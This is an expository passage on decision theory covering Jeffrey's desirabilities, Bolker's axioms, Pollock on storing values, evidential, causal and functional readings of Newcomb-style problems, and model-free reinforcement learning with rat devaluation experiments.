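Once she has firmly decided on lemonade, the desirability of hot weather rises to 8 and that of cold weather falls to −2. She likes each drink in each kind of weather as much as before, and only her belief about what she will do has changed. So although Jeffrey gives every proposition both a probability and a value, the value depends partly on the agent's beliefs and can change without the agent coming to care about anything new.

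In this framework, an act is a proposition like any other, except that the agent can make it true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that the agent seems to assess her own options from a third-person perspective, which is arguably a weakness if the theory is meant to capture a decision-maker's point of view.

### The Averaging axiom

Jeffrey's theory has its own representation theorem, which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved in the 1960s. Its distinctive condition, *Averaging*, applies to two propositions that cannot both be true. If the agent prefers one to the other, their disjunction ("one or the other is true") must rank between them. If she ranks them equally, the disjunction must rank equally with both. Herrmann's example is someone who prefers visiting the Museum of Jurassic Technology to visiting the Getty Museum. She should rank visiting one or the other below a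 sure visit to the first and above a sure visit to the second.

The shopper's numbers satisfy this condition. The weekend will certainly be either hot or cold, and the desirability of that disjunction is 0.7 × 4.5 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.75, which lies between 4.5 and 2. Any ordering based on averages also satisfies the condition. In *The Logic of Decision*, his notes for a symposium in Jeffrey's honour, Bolker (1998) gives the standard example, which orders sets by the expected value of some function.

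Averaging constrains preferences in some of the same ways as the independence axiom but demands less, and Allais's choices do not directly contradict it. Herrmann shows the difference with an example adapted from Jeffrey. He would rather receive a billion Canadian dollars than have fine weather next week. But he would also rather learn "there will be fine weather or a nuclear war" than "I will receive a billion dollars or there will be a nuclear war", because war is far less likely than fine weather but far more likely than his receiving a billion dollars. If the first statement is true, there will almost certainly be fine weather, whereas if the second is true, there will almost certainly be a war.

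Replacing fine weather with something better has made the whole prospect worse. This can happen because propositions joined by "or" keep the odds the agent already gives them, so the replacement can change the odds. It cannot happen with lotteries, because the theorist sets the odds and can keep them the same for both prizes.

The theorem also needs a condition called *Impartiality*, which is based on a test of whether two propositions are equally probable. Suppose p and q cannot both be true, the agent ranks them equally, and she prefers a third proposition r that is incompatible with both. If p is less probable than q, then "p or r" gives her a higher chance of r than "q or r" does, so she should prefer "p or r". If she is indifferent between the two, p and q must be equally probable. Impartiality requires the test to give the same result whichever r we use. This is a less natural requirement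 than Averaging, as Jeffrey admitted: "The axiom is there because we need it". Even with both conditions, the agent's preferences usually do not fix a single set of probabilities.

### Outcomes all the way down

Savage assigns utilities to ultimate outcomes and expected utilities to acts. Jeffrey has only one kind of value, because every proposition in his theory can be divided further. For example, the 8 that the shopper gives to lemonade on a hot weekend may itself be an average. If there is a 60 per cent chance that her friend will come, which would make it worth 10, and a 40 per cent chance that she will drink alone, which would make it worth 5, the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8.

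If we calculate the desirability of lemonade from three possibilities instead of two, we get the same answer as before: 0.42 × 10 + 0.28 × 5 + 0.3 × (−2) = 5. The answer would still be 5 if we also divided the friend's visit according to how long she stays. Since any partition gives the same result, the shopper can stop wherever it is convenient and need not look for outcomes that settle everything she cares about. Bolker's theorem requires that a further division always be possible. The usual justification is that we can split any proposition in two according to how some coin would land if someone tossed it.

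Values can attach to whole worlds in Jeffrey's framework, although the agent can make her decisions without ever describing one. In 1977, Jeffrey recovered a utility function on possible worlds from the desirabilities of propositions. The desirability of a proposition is then the average utility of the worlds in which it is true. Herrmann therefore thinks some philosophers go too far when they infer that Jeffrey's theory does away with ultimate bearers of value.

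### An agent that is part of its world

In *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (2025), Herrmann, Aydin Mohseni and Ben Levinstein prefer Jeffrey's framework because it suits an agent who regards herself as part of nature. They require a model of such an agent to contain every proposition she can entertain, including those about herself (*richness*), and to leave out whatever she considers impossible (*austerity*). This view of the agent is close to what the AI researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call *embedded agency*. An embedded agent is part of its environment, whereas the agents in standard AI textbooks are separate from it and interact with it only through fixed inputs and outputs.

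Savage's framework fails the richness requirement because "I will go left" is not a state, so the hiker has no credence in it. It also fails the austerity requirement because it relies on invented acts. Jeffrey objected to one that would bring about a nuclear war next week if a coin landed heads and fine weather if it landed tails. To take this act seriously, an agent would have to adopt bizarre ideas about what causes wars and weather, and she would then no longer have the beliefs that the theorist set out to measure. Jeffrey's framework requires only combinations of propositions formed with "and", "or" and "not", excluding any that the agent considers impossible.

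Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that an adequate decision theory must not give an agent probabilities for the acts she is choosing between. Elliott, in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, maintains that such credences are possible and that they cause difficulties for theorems in Savage's style. The shopper's calculations support Elliott up to a point. She needed some view about which drink she would buy in order to say how much she hoped for hot weather, but she didn't need one to compare the drinks, because she valued each drink on the assumption that she had bought it.

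One reader of the post also pointed out that a "state" in Savage's framework can be anything that, together with an act, fixes an outcome, so a theorist could include facts about the agent in the states. The same reader suspected that Jeffrey's framework achieves its austerity by requiring the agent to have a more structured and theory-laden set of objects than a plain ranking. Broadening the definition of a state may well provide richness, but it does not help with austerity, because Savage would still need every function from the new states to the outcomes.

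An event can have probability zero and still be possible. If a constant of nature could take any value in a continuous range, each exact value has probability zero, yet one of them is correct. A model that leaves out everything with probability zero would leave out the truth. Bolker's mathematics avoids this case by excluding possible propositions that have probability zero, but then the agent cannot consider an exact value at all.

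A third objection concerned the word "today". Suppose that on each of seven days you choose one of two envelopes, one of which holds $100, and then forget what you did. On the first day chance decides which envelope holds the money. On every later day it is in the one you did not pick the day before. If you believe that the first envelope has a 50 per cent chance of holding the money each day, you will expect to win $350 by always picking it, but you can win only on the first day. If you conclude that the money is usually in the second envelope and switch to that one, the money will usually be in the first. The objector argued that "the money is in the first envelope today" therefore has no proper probability, although you can plainly entertain it.

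One author replied that richness requires only a record of the credences an agent actually has, and doesn't guarantee that those credences are good. This seems fair, since words like "today" cause problems for probability theory in both frameworks.

Austerity also makes it harder to make sense of the thought "I should have picked the other one", which concerns something the agent now knows did not happen. The authors accept this and suggest that such thoughts are often really lessons for similar choices in the future.

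Herrmann identifies a gap in Jeffrey's theory that is separate from these objections. An act is a proposition the agent can make true, but the theory doesn't specify which propositions those are, so the theorist has to supply the list. Herrmann proposes to identify them by checking whether the agent's probabilities follow her desirabilities. His example is the titan Hyperion, who is considering whether to fight Apollo and thinks it worthwhile only if Apollo's sister Artemis stays away. If Hyperion controls whether he fights, he should think a fight less likely when he learns that Artemis will join in. The shopper, by contrast, doesn't control the weather, so her probability for hot weather will not rise when she discovers another reason to want it.

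### Why no mind stores a value for every world

A theory can easily assign a utility to each possible world, but an agent also has to store its values. In *Evaluative Cognition*, the philosopher John Pollock examines this problem for both humans and machines, starting from the number of states the world could be in. Each additional yes-or-no feature doubles that number, so three features give 8 possible worlds and 300 give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. That is around two trillion times the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe, and 300 is a very low guess at how many features could matter to what an agent should do.

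Ramsey and Savage showed how to get utilities from preferences, but Pollock argues that a full preference ranking would be far too big for a mind to store. Leaving out combinations the agent is indifferent to saves little, because "ice cream on a Tuesday" still needs a place if the agent cares about ice cream but not Tuesdays. The ranking shrinks more if any combination missing from it takes the rank of its largest listed part, so that ice cream on a Tuesday ranks with ice cream. But the ranking must still include combinations of the features that do matter. Pollock thinks people care about at least 150 simple features. If each is either present or absent, there are about 10⁴⁵ combinations, far more than the roughly 10⁹ bits that, by an estimate he cites, the brain stores.

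His solution is to store numbers for simple features and add them up. If ice cream is worth 5 and a walk is worth 3, then ice cream and a walk are worth 8, and nobody needs to store the 8. For 150 yes-or-no features, about 300 entries would be enough. Rankings can't be added up this way. Someone who knows only that she prefers ice cream to a walk and a walk to a nap can't tell whether she prefers ice cream alone to both a walk and a nap.

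Some features affect one another's value, and Pollock's agent handles these by storing exceptions. Ice cream is much less pleasant straight after a dill pickle, so the agent stores a separate value for that combination and uses it instead of the sum. Where two stored combinations overlap, the agent adds their values and subtracts the value of the part they share. If ice cream is worth 5, ice cream with a friend 9, and ice cream on a hot day 8, then ice cream with a friend on a hot day is worth 9 + 8 − 5 = 12. For features that vary continuously, the agent stores a formula, which might make an ice cream worth less the farther away it is.

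Pollock's agent adds values only when descriptions are joined by "and". To evaluate "p or q", it averages the value of p and the value of "q and not p", weighting each by its probability given that "p or q" is true. This is Jeffrey's equation with a partition of two. The agent can therefore calculate the value of a fully described situation without probabilities, but it needs them for any prospect that could turn out in more than one way, which includes nearly every plan.

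This method works only if most features contribute to value independently, which Pollock recognises as a substantive assumption. The method can still tolerate many exceptions, since a brain could store one for each of the 11,175 pairs among 150 features. The number of values to store becomes huge again only if value depends on large groups of features in ways that cannot be reduced to smaller groups. The argument also doesn't show that worlds have no values. A short list of features and a rule for adding up their values assign a value to every world the features describe, and the agent can calculate any particular one when it needs to.

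Pollock also asks where the stored numbers come from. The designer of a simple machine for a narrow environment could enter them by hand. But a more sophisticated agent must add entries as it learns. It cannot value democracy, for example, without the concept of democracy, which it is unlikely to have until it knows a good deal about the world. Pollock thinks that in people the entries rest on a feeling he calls *situation-liking*, which is roughly how satisfied someone is with her present situation. He imagines a woman who longs to travel abroad but then finds the flights boring and hates the food. He says it would be irrational for her to go on wanting to travel.

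If Pollock is right, the most basic values in a human mind do not attach to outcomes, propositions or worlds, because a feeling of satisfaction need not be about anything. Beliefs still influence the feeling, and false beliefs can distort it. Pollock would be content if a machine convinced him that he had found a unified theory of physics, but he wants to find the theory, not just think he has. He therefore measures the value of a situation by how much the agent would like it if they knew all the relevant facts.

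## How should an action be linked to the worlds it might lead to?

An agent could have a utility and a probability for every possible world and still not know what to do. Her probabilities measure how likely each world is overall, but to compare two acts she needs to know how likely each world is *if* she performs one or the other. The hiker at the fork could ignore this difference, because her choice had no bearing on which world she was in.

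The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who ignores that his chance of passing depends on whether he studies. He reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass, and also if he is going to fail, so he should not study. Suppose passing is worth 10 to him, the effort of studying subtracts 1, and he puts his overall chance of passing at 50 per cent. If he uses that figure for both acts, studying scores 4 and not studying scores 5. But with an 80 per cent chance of passing if he studies and a 20 per cent chance if he doesn't, studying scores 7 and not studying scores 2.

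Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, start from a general formula that leaves the link between act and world open. In the notation used here, it is

EU(A) = P(W₁ if A) × u(W₁) + P(W₂ if A) × u(W₂) + …

Decision theorists disagree about how to read the "if" that links an action to its possible outcomes. In 1999, James Joyce proved a representation theorem that covers more than one reading. He concluded that the rival theories value prospects in the same way and differ only in "the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated". Two agents with the same utilities and the same probabilities for worlds could therefore choose differently.

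### Evidential, causal and functional readings

In *evidential decision theory*, the "if" is ordinary conditional probability:

P(W if A) = P(W | A) = P(W and A) / P(A)

This is how Jeffrey's equation treats acts. The agent asks how good the news would be if she learned that she had done A.

An event can be evidence of a good outcome without helping to cause it. If you toss a coin of unknown bias and it lands heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will too, but the first toss does not influence the second. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learned that she took the $1, we might guess that she had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But taking the $1 would not make the stranger appear, and would normally just leave her $99 worse off.

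*Causal decision theory* evaluates an act by what it would bring about. Robert Stalnaker suggested in a 1972 letter to David Lewis that the agent should use the probability of the conditional "if I did A, W would be the case". Allan Gibbard and William Harper published a fuller version in 1978. But some such conditionals may have no definite truth value. If nobody tosses a coin, for example, it may be neither true that it would have landed heads nor true that it would have landed tails.

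Lewis avoided the problem by putting the causal facts into the states. A *dependency hypothesis* is a full account of how the things an agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does. If K₁, K₂ and so on are the dependency hypotheses, then

EU(A) = P(K₁) × u(K₁ and A) + P(K₂) × u(K₂ and A) + …

The probabilities in this formula are the same for every act. Savage's theory needed states with this property for the smoker deciding whether to quit. A newer version uses the causal diagrams of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The agent sets her act directly in the diagram, recalculates everything downstream of it and leaves the rest unchanged. Pearl writes the resulting probability as P(W | do(A)).

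Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a third reading, *functional decision theory*. They regard an agent's decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, which takes her beliefs and goals and returns an act. She should ask what would follow if that function had a different output:

P(W if A) = P(W | do(my decision function outputs A))

If someone else has accurately modelled her decision function, their prediction changes along with her act. A close relative, *updateless decision theory*, evaluates whole policies. A policy specifies an act for everything the agent might observe, and she scores it using the probabilities she had before she observed anything:

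EU(policy) = P(W₁ if policy) × u(W₁) + P(W₂ if policy) × u(W₂) + …

The evidential, causal and functional readings agree whenever an act is correlated only with things it causes. Under all three, the student should study.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case in which the readings disagree, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already predicted her choice. If the prediction was that she would take only the opaque box, the predictor put $1,000,000 in it. Otherwise, the predictor left it empty.

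| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

We can treat dollars as units of utility. On the evidential reading, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so the agent should take one box.

On the causal reading, her choice cannot affect what is already in the box. If p is her probability that it holds the million, taking only that box is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is.

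On the functional reading, the prediction varies with the output of her decision function, so the expected payoffs are again $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. She should take one box, as on the evidential reading, but for a different reason.

Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If the predictor is right with probability r, taking one box has an expected value of r × $1,000,000 and taking both has an expected value of $1,000 + (1 − r) × $1,000,000, so one box is better when r is above 0.5005. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that if the large prize were only ten times the small one, the threshold would still be 0.55.

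Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60 per cent of the time, though Neal doubts this. Anyone who switches to both boxes at that accuracy is not following the evidential rule, under which the expected value is still $600,000 for one box and $401,000 for both.

The main argument for one-boxing is that people who take one box usually leave with a million dollars, while people who take both usually leave with a thousand. Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor is rewarding irrational people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they can also accept that it is rational, before the predictor examines you, to cultivate a disposition to take one box. They still hold that taking both boxes is the rational act once the money is in place.

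Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, imagines a policymaker who could get a whole population to follow either causal or evidential decision theory, and calculates when each would make people richer. The causal theory gets each person an extra $1,000 from the transparent box, but it may also make the predictor more likely to leave the opaque box empty. The causal population is richer only if that probability rises by less than 1,000/1,000,000, or a tenth of a percentage point. If the predictor relies only on facts such as age and education, which the policy does not change, the causal population is richer. If she can detect people's decision theory from their body language or brain activity, the evidential population will probably be richer. Sjölander is comparing rules adopted before the prediction, so a causal decision theorist can accept his results and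 still take both boxes.

### Could there be such a predictor?

Many philosophers regard Newcomb's problem as science fiction. Neal argues that a real predictor could beat the 50.05 per cent threshold by sorting people into groups, such as philosophy graduate students, and recording what members of each group tend to choose.

What participants know about themselves can remove the conflict between the theories. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019) in which an oracle who is right 99 per cent of the time asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that most such students strongly favour taking both boxes. She can therefore work out before she decides that the opaque box is empty, so she should take both boxes even on the evidential rule. The theories conflict only if her choice gives her information about the prediction that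 she does not already have.

Neal thinks that realistic cases can meet this condition, and that people in them should take both boxes. Near-perfect accuracy, he thinks, would require the predictor to simulate each participant's thoughts, which is beyond present technology. If such a simulation would be conscious, a participant could not tell whether she was the original or the simulation. Neal argues that she should then take one box even on the causal theory, because if she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box. This argument seems to assume that the simulation would care how much money the original receives.

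### The smoking lesion

In other cases the evidential rule seems to give the wrong answer. In an example from Brian Skyrms (1980), a lesion makes people love smoking and also tends to give them cancer, but smoking itself does not cause cancer. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, 99 per cent of people with the lesion get a fatal cancer, compared with 1 per cent of people without it. An agent who cannot tell whether she has the lesion values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding a death from cancer at $1,000,000.

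Suppose that 90 per cent of smokers have the lesion and 10 per cent of non-smokers do. The probability of cancer given that she smokes is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892, and given that she refrains it is 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.108. On the evidential rule, smoking is worth 0.108 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $109,000 and refraining is worth $892,000, so she should refrain. But refraining will not remove the lesion if she has it, so she would be giving up a harmless pleasure just to avoid evidence that she has it. On the causal rule, her probability of cancer is the same whatever she does, so smoking is better by $1,000.

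Evidential decision theorists can reply that she knows more about herself than the statistics show. The lesion leads people to smoke by giving them a craving, and she can tell by introspection whether she has one. Once she knows that, whether she goes on to smoke is no further evidence about the lesion:

P(cancer | smoke and craving) = P(cancer | refrain and craving)

The same holds if she has no craving. Introspection *screens off* the correlation between smoking and cancer, so she should smoke under the evidential rule. Philosophers call this the "tickle defence", after the felt urge. Yudkowsky and Soares credit a version to Ellery Eells.

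Sjölander's model gives a similar result without assuming that the agent can feel anything. If an agent strictly follows either the evidential or the causal theory, that theory and her beliefs about the world determine her choice. If the lesion affects neither, it cannot influence what she chooses, even if it strongly influences other people's choices. A correlation found among ordinary smokers would then be a poor guide to her case.

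Both replies fail if the lesion works in some other way, such as by distorting her reasoning without her noticing or by altering her picture of the world. Defenders can answer that such cases are rare. Schwarz (2018) writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that Arif Ahmed and Huw Price have argued convincingly that medical problems of the required kind would have to be highly unusual.

An evidential decision theorist who relies on the tickle defence for the lesion may be unable to cite the wealth of one-boxers as support for the theory. If an agent can detect her own leaning towards one box or two, she may learn nothing more about the prediction from her final choice, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that evidential agents who use the defence take both boxes.

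### The case for functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares want an agent who takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem. Gibbard and Harper had argued that nobody could consistently do both, since in each case the outcome that matters most depends on something the act cannot affect. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the cases differ because only the predictor models the agent's reasoning.

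They test the difference by offering a causal agent two binding commitments in advance. She would commit to taking one box before the predictor examines her, because this would make the predictor more likely to leave the million, but she would refuse to commit to not smoking, because that would not make cancer any less likely.

They illustrate how a prediction can depend on an act with a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work properly, they will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Similarly, if someone plays a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin who reasons exactly as she does, their choices will match. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal agent defects because she gains $1,000 by doing so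 whatever her twin does, so the twins end up with $1,000 each. A functional agent cooperates because she treats both choices as outputs of the same function.

The functional theory differs from both its rivals in a case based on one by Derek Parfit. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and offers her a lift to the city if she promises to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the promise but can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000. Once she is in the city, paying will cause nothing good, so a causal agent refuses to pay. An evidential agent also refuses, because she already knows she is safe, and learning that she had paid would mean only that she was $1,000 poorer. If the traveller can foresee that she won't pay, she cannot sincerely promise to, and the driver will probably leave her behind.

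An updateless agent compares the policies from the start. A traveller who will pay has a 99 per cent chance of losing $1,000 and a 1 per cent chance of dying, for an expected loss of $10,990. A traveller who will not pay has a 99 per cent chance of dying, for an expected loss of $990,000. The updateless agent therefore pays, and so does a functional agent.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that a causal agent who expected to face such problems would want to stop being one, and they doubt that a correct theory of rationality would advise its followers to abandon it. Levinstein and Soares (2020) defended functional decision theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in the *Journal of Philosophy*, with new counterexamples to both the causal and evidential theories.

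### Is it rational to ignore what you can see?

Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, considers someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The victim knows he will never face such a situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone. On the functional theory he should refuse, because blackmailers tend to leave people alone if they can predict a refusal. Schwarz calls this insane, because the victim is already being blackmailed and refusing now cannot prevent that.

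*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) gives a starker example. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one holds a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you and put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that you would take the right one. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Under functional decision theory, you should take the left box, because if your decision function had that output, she would almost certainly not have put a bomb there. MacAskill objects that when you know exactly what each act will lead to, you should pick the one with the better result.

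Abram Demski, an AI researcher, replied that we should judge the choice by the probabilities that applied before anyone knew where the bomb was. A policy of taking the left box almost always saves $100 and leads to death once in 10²⁴ cases, so by that standard it is the better policy unless you consider burning to death worse than losing $10²⁶. This calculation is correct, but it does not explain why someone who can see the bomb should still use those probabilities, which was MacAskill's question.

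Another commenter pointed out that MacAskill does not specify what the simulated person saw. If the simulation saw no bomb, updateless decision theory gives the sensible policy of taking the left box when it is empty and the right box when it holds a bomb. If the simulation did see a bomb, you cannot be sure that you are not the simulation. A selfish person would still take the right box, because the choice makes no difference to her if she is the simulation and saves her life if she is not. But updateless decision theory assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, without marking which person in them is "me". The commenter thought this made the theory a poor fit for selfish humans but not necessarily for AI systems.

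### Supposing the impossible

A mathematical function's output could not have been different. If an agent's decision function outputs "one box", then supposing that it outputs "both boxes" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Schwarz notes that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so if the function had output "both boxes", the opaque box would have been empty and would also have contained a million dollars.

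Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge they have no full account of such suppositions. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. This seems a good answer for an agent who has not yet worked out what she will decide, since mathematicians don't yet know whether the conjecture is true. It is less helpful once she knows her decision. Schwarz suggests that she could instead suppose she is the kind of agent who takes both boxes, which is false but not impossible.

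The theory also needs a test for whether a prediction depends on the agent's decision function. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She isn't running or representing anyone's decision function, so a functional agent would apparently treat the correlation as merely statistical and take both boxes. Demski suggested accepting this result. MacAskill thinks this gives up much of the theory's appeal, because the intuition for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

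Neal's realistic predictor, who sorts people into groups, is of this kind. If Neal and MacAskill are both right, causal and functional agents would both take two boxes when facing a predictor we could build today, and one box when facing a predictor who simulated them. They would still disagree about the desert and bomb cases.

MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about which function a physical process computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when ours does not. The two calculators compute the same function if the sign means "positive" in that country, but different functions if it means "negative". The physical processes alone do not determine which function is computed, so whether the predictor has run your function may depend on how someone interprets her outputs. Demski thinks that other decision theories face related difficulties, for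 example when an agent is a computer program that can prove too much about its own actions.

### Which agents do better?

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument is that agents who follow functional decision theory get more utility. Schwarz replies that this depends on what we count. Among people already being blackmailed, those who pay do better, but those known to refuse may do better once we also count how often people get blackmailed. Schwarz accepts that selfish functional agents often do better on average across a population. He thinks it is fairer to compare agents facing the same problem, however they came to face it, but admits he cannot prove this.

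He also describes a case in which functional agents seem to do worse on either test. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows they would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist, and he believes his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant having no children, he would probably never have been born. A functional agent in his position therefore has children and is miserable, while a causal agent has none and is happier.

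MacAskill proposes assessing acts and dispositions separately, both by their causal consequences. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can then be the right act even if it is better to be a cooperative person. Schwarz adds that we could get much of the same behaviour by changing an agent's values. An agent who follows causal decision theory will cooperate with her twin if she cares about the twin as much as herself, and will refuse to pay a blackmailer if she is proud enough to prefer ruin to submission.

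Others have tried to revise the causal theory. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment thinks Newcomb cases support causal decision theory but some of Ahmed's examples support evidential decision theory. He proposes judging an act by the worlds where the agent performs it and where every fact that her decision does not causally affect is the same as in the actual world.

### Can you predict your own choice while making it?

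The definition of P(W | A) divides by P(A), the agent's probability that she will do A. If she is certain that she will take both boxes, P(one box) is zero and the evidential value of taking one box is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an evidential agent who is certain beforehand that she will perform an act has to perform it, however bad it is. Schwarz replies that conditional probabilities may still make sense when P(A) is zero, and that an undefined value shouldn't be treated as a low one.

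Isaac Levi argued that a deliberating agent should not assign probabilities to her own options at all, because she cannot regard herself as free to choose an act while predicting how likely she is to choose it. He called this "deliberation crowds out prediction" and used it to criticise causal decision theory, which he thought required such predictions. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi discusses Wlodek Rabinowicz's distinction between a weak thesis, that the agent assigns no option a probability of zero or one, and a strong thesis, that she assigns her options no probabilities at all. Levi rejects the weak thesis as Rabinowicz states it.

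Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, examines an argument based on betting. We can often measure someone's credence by the odds at which she will bet. But suppose someone offers the hiker a bet that costs $9 and pays $10 if she goes left. She can make sure of winning by going left, so whether she accepts depends on whether a $1 profit is worth going left for. We therefore can't infer from her answer how likely she thought she was to go left. A related argument is that probabilities for one's own options are useless because they could not help one choose. Rabinowicz finds neither argument conclusive. Betting odds fail to measure credences about one's own acts, but one could still have those credences.

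In *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), Joyce argues against Levi that nothing in the causal theory forces an agent to predict her own acts, and Lewis's formula does not contain P(A), the probability of the act. But Joyce also thinks that agency and freedom require the ability to form beliefs about what one will do, even though those beliefs do not justify the choice.

An agent's beliefs about its own act can still matter indirectly, through what they imply about a prediction. Schwarz's *Three kinds of preference* describes a case with three options and a highly reliable predictor whose prediction the agent cannot affect.

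| | A predicted | B predicted | C predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| Choose B | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Choose C | 5 | 10 | 9 |

If a causal agent starts by thinking each prediction equally likely, A scores about 5.3 and B and C each score 8. But if she settles on B, she will expect the predictor to have foreseen it, and then A would yield 11 instead of 10. If she settles on C, B would yield 10 instead of 9. Only A gives her no reason to switch, because when the predictor has foreseen A, no other option yields more than 5. Schwarz concludes that a rational agent ends up choosing A, even though she began by ranking B above it. An agent with no credences about her own choice could not follow this reasoning as he states it.

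In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek argued against many of the main arguments for Levi's thesis and suggested several uses for credences about one's own options. Katia Vavova replied in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) that he had overlooked the most plausible version of the thesis and a deeper puzzle about how people deciding what to do should treat evidence about what they are likely to do.

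Even if Levi is right, evidential decision theory could still work. Its formula requires only the probability of each world given each act, and an agent could have those probabilities without deriving them from P(A), as the shopper could when comparing lemonade with cocoa.

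## Can an agent choose from values stored for actions alone?

In all the decision rules described so far, the agent calculates a number for each option from its beliefs and values. It could instead store one number for each action, based on how well that action has turned out before. In *reinforcement learning*, the study of how agents learn from rewards, researchers call the first method *model-based* and the second *model-free*. The "model" is whatever the agent uses to predict the results of its actions.

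A model-free agent needs a rule for revising its numbers. The usual rule moves the stored value part of the way towards the latest payoff:

new value = old value + α × (payoff − old value)

The *learning rate*, α, is between 0 and 1, and the difference in brackets is the *prediction error*.

Suppose an agent has stored a value of 1 for option A and 0.5 for option B, both accurate, and always picks the option with the higher value. A's reward then drops to 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first reward of 0 lowers A's stored value to 1 + 0.1 × (0 − 1) = 0.9. The next six lower it to 0.81, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.53 and 0.48. The agent therefore chooses A seven times before it prefers B, and misses 3.5 units of reward that it would have got from B. An agent that plans would switch to B as soon as it knew about the drop.

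A planner that doesn't know about the drop also has to learn from experience. The model-free agent could learn faster with a higher learning rate, and at 0.5 it would switch after two trials. But when rewards depend on chance, a high learning rate can make the agent abandon the better action after one bad result. If A yields 2 or 0 with equal probability, it is still worth 1 on average, but with a learning rate of 0.6 a single 0 would lower its stored value from 1 to 0.4. The agent would then always choose B, because it updates A's value only when it tries A.

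Rewards often arrive only after several actions. For these cases, *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* sets out a standard rule in which the prediction error is

reward + stored value of the next action − stored value of this action

An action that leads to a valuable next action gains value, even if it produces no reward directly. This lets the agent learn a long route to a reward without being able to predict where any step will take it.

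### Beliefs and goals in a single number

Suppose a rat has a stored value of 0.5 for pressing a lever that delivers food pellets. The pellets might be worth 1 and arrive half the time, or be worth 0.5 and arrive every time. A planner would store the probability and the worth separately and multiply them. If pellets began to make it ill, it could set their worth to 0, and every action that leads only to pellets would lose its value. If it found the lever broken, it could set the probability to 0 and still want pellets from elsewhere.

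The model-free agent can't make either change separately. The chance of a pellet and its worth both contributed to the 0.5, but no part of the number represents either one alone. In the example of A and B, the agent takes seven trials to switch from A, both when A stops delivering something good and when the agent stops liking what A delivers.

Jeffrey's desirabilities also mix belief with value, which is why the shopper hoped more for hot weather once she had decided on lemonade. But she could recalculate her desirabilities from the beliefs and values behind them. A stored action value is more like the result of such a calculation, kept without the beliefs and values that produced it.

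This agent still needs a way to value each outcome when it arrives, but that valuation affects whether it chooses an action only after it has tried the action and experienced the result.

### Do rats know what they are pressing for?

Psychologists can test for this difference by changing an outcome's value without letting the animal experience the action and the changed outcome together. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type whether or not they pressed. They then taught one group to avoid the earned food and the other to avoid the free food, by making the rats ill after they ate it.

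Finally, the experimenters let the rats press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything. If it had delivered the food, the rats could have learned during the test that pressing now led to something nasty. A model-free agent would press as much as before, since nothing had happened to change its value for pressing. But the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others. The result held whether the rats had received the two foods on separate days or alternately within each session.

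General sickness or loss of appetite cannot easily explain the result, because both groups had acquired an aversion, and later tests confirmed the aversions were about equally strong. The rats seem to have combined something they had learned about the lever with their new aversion to the food.

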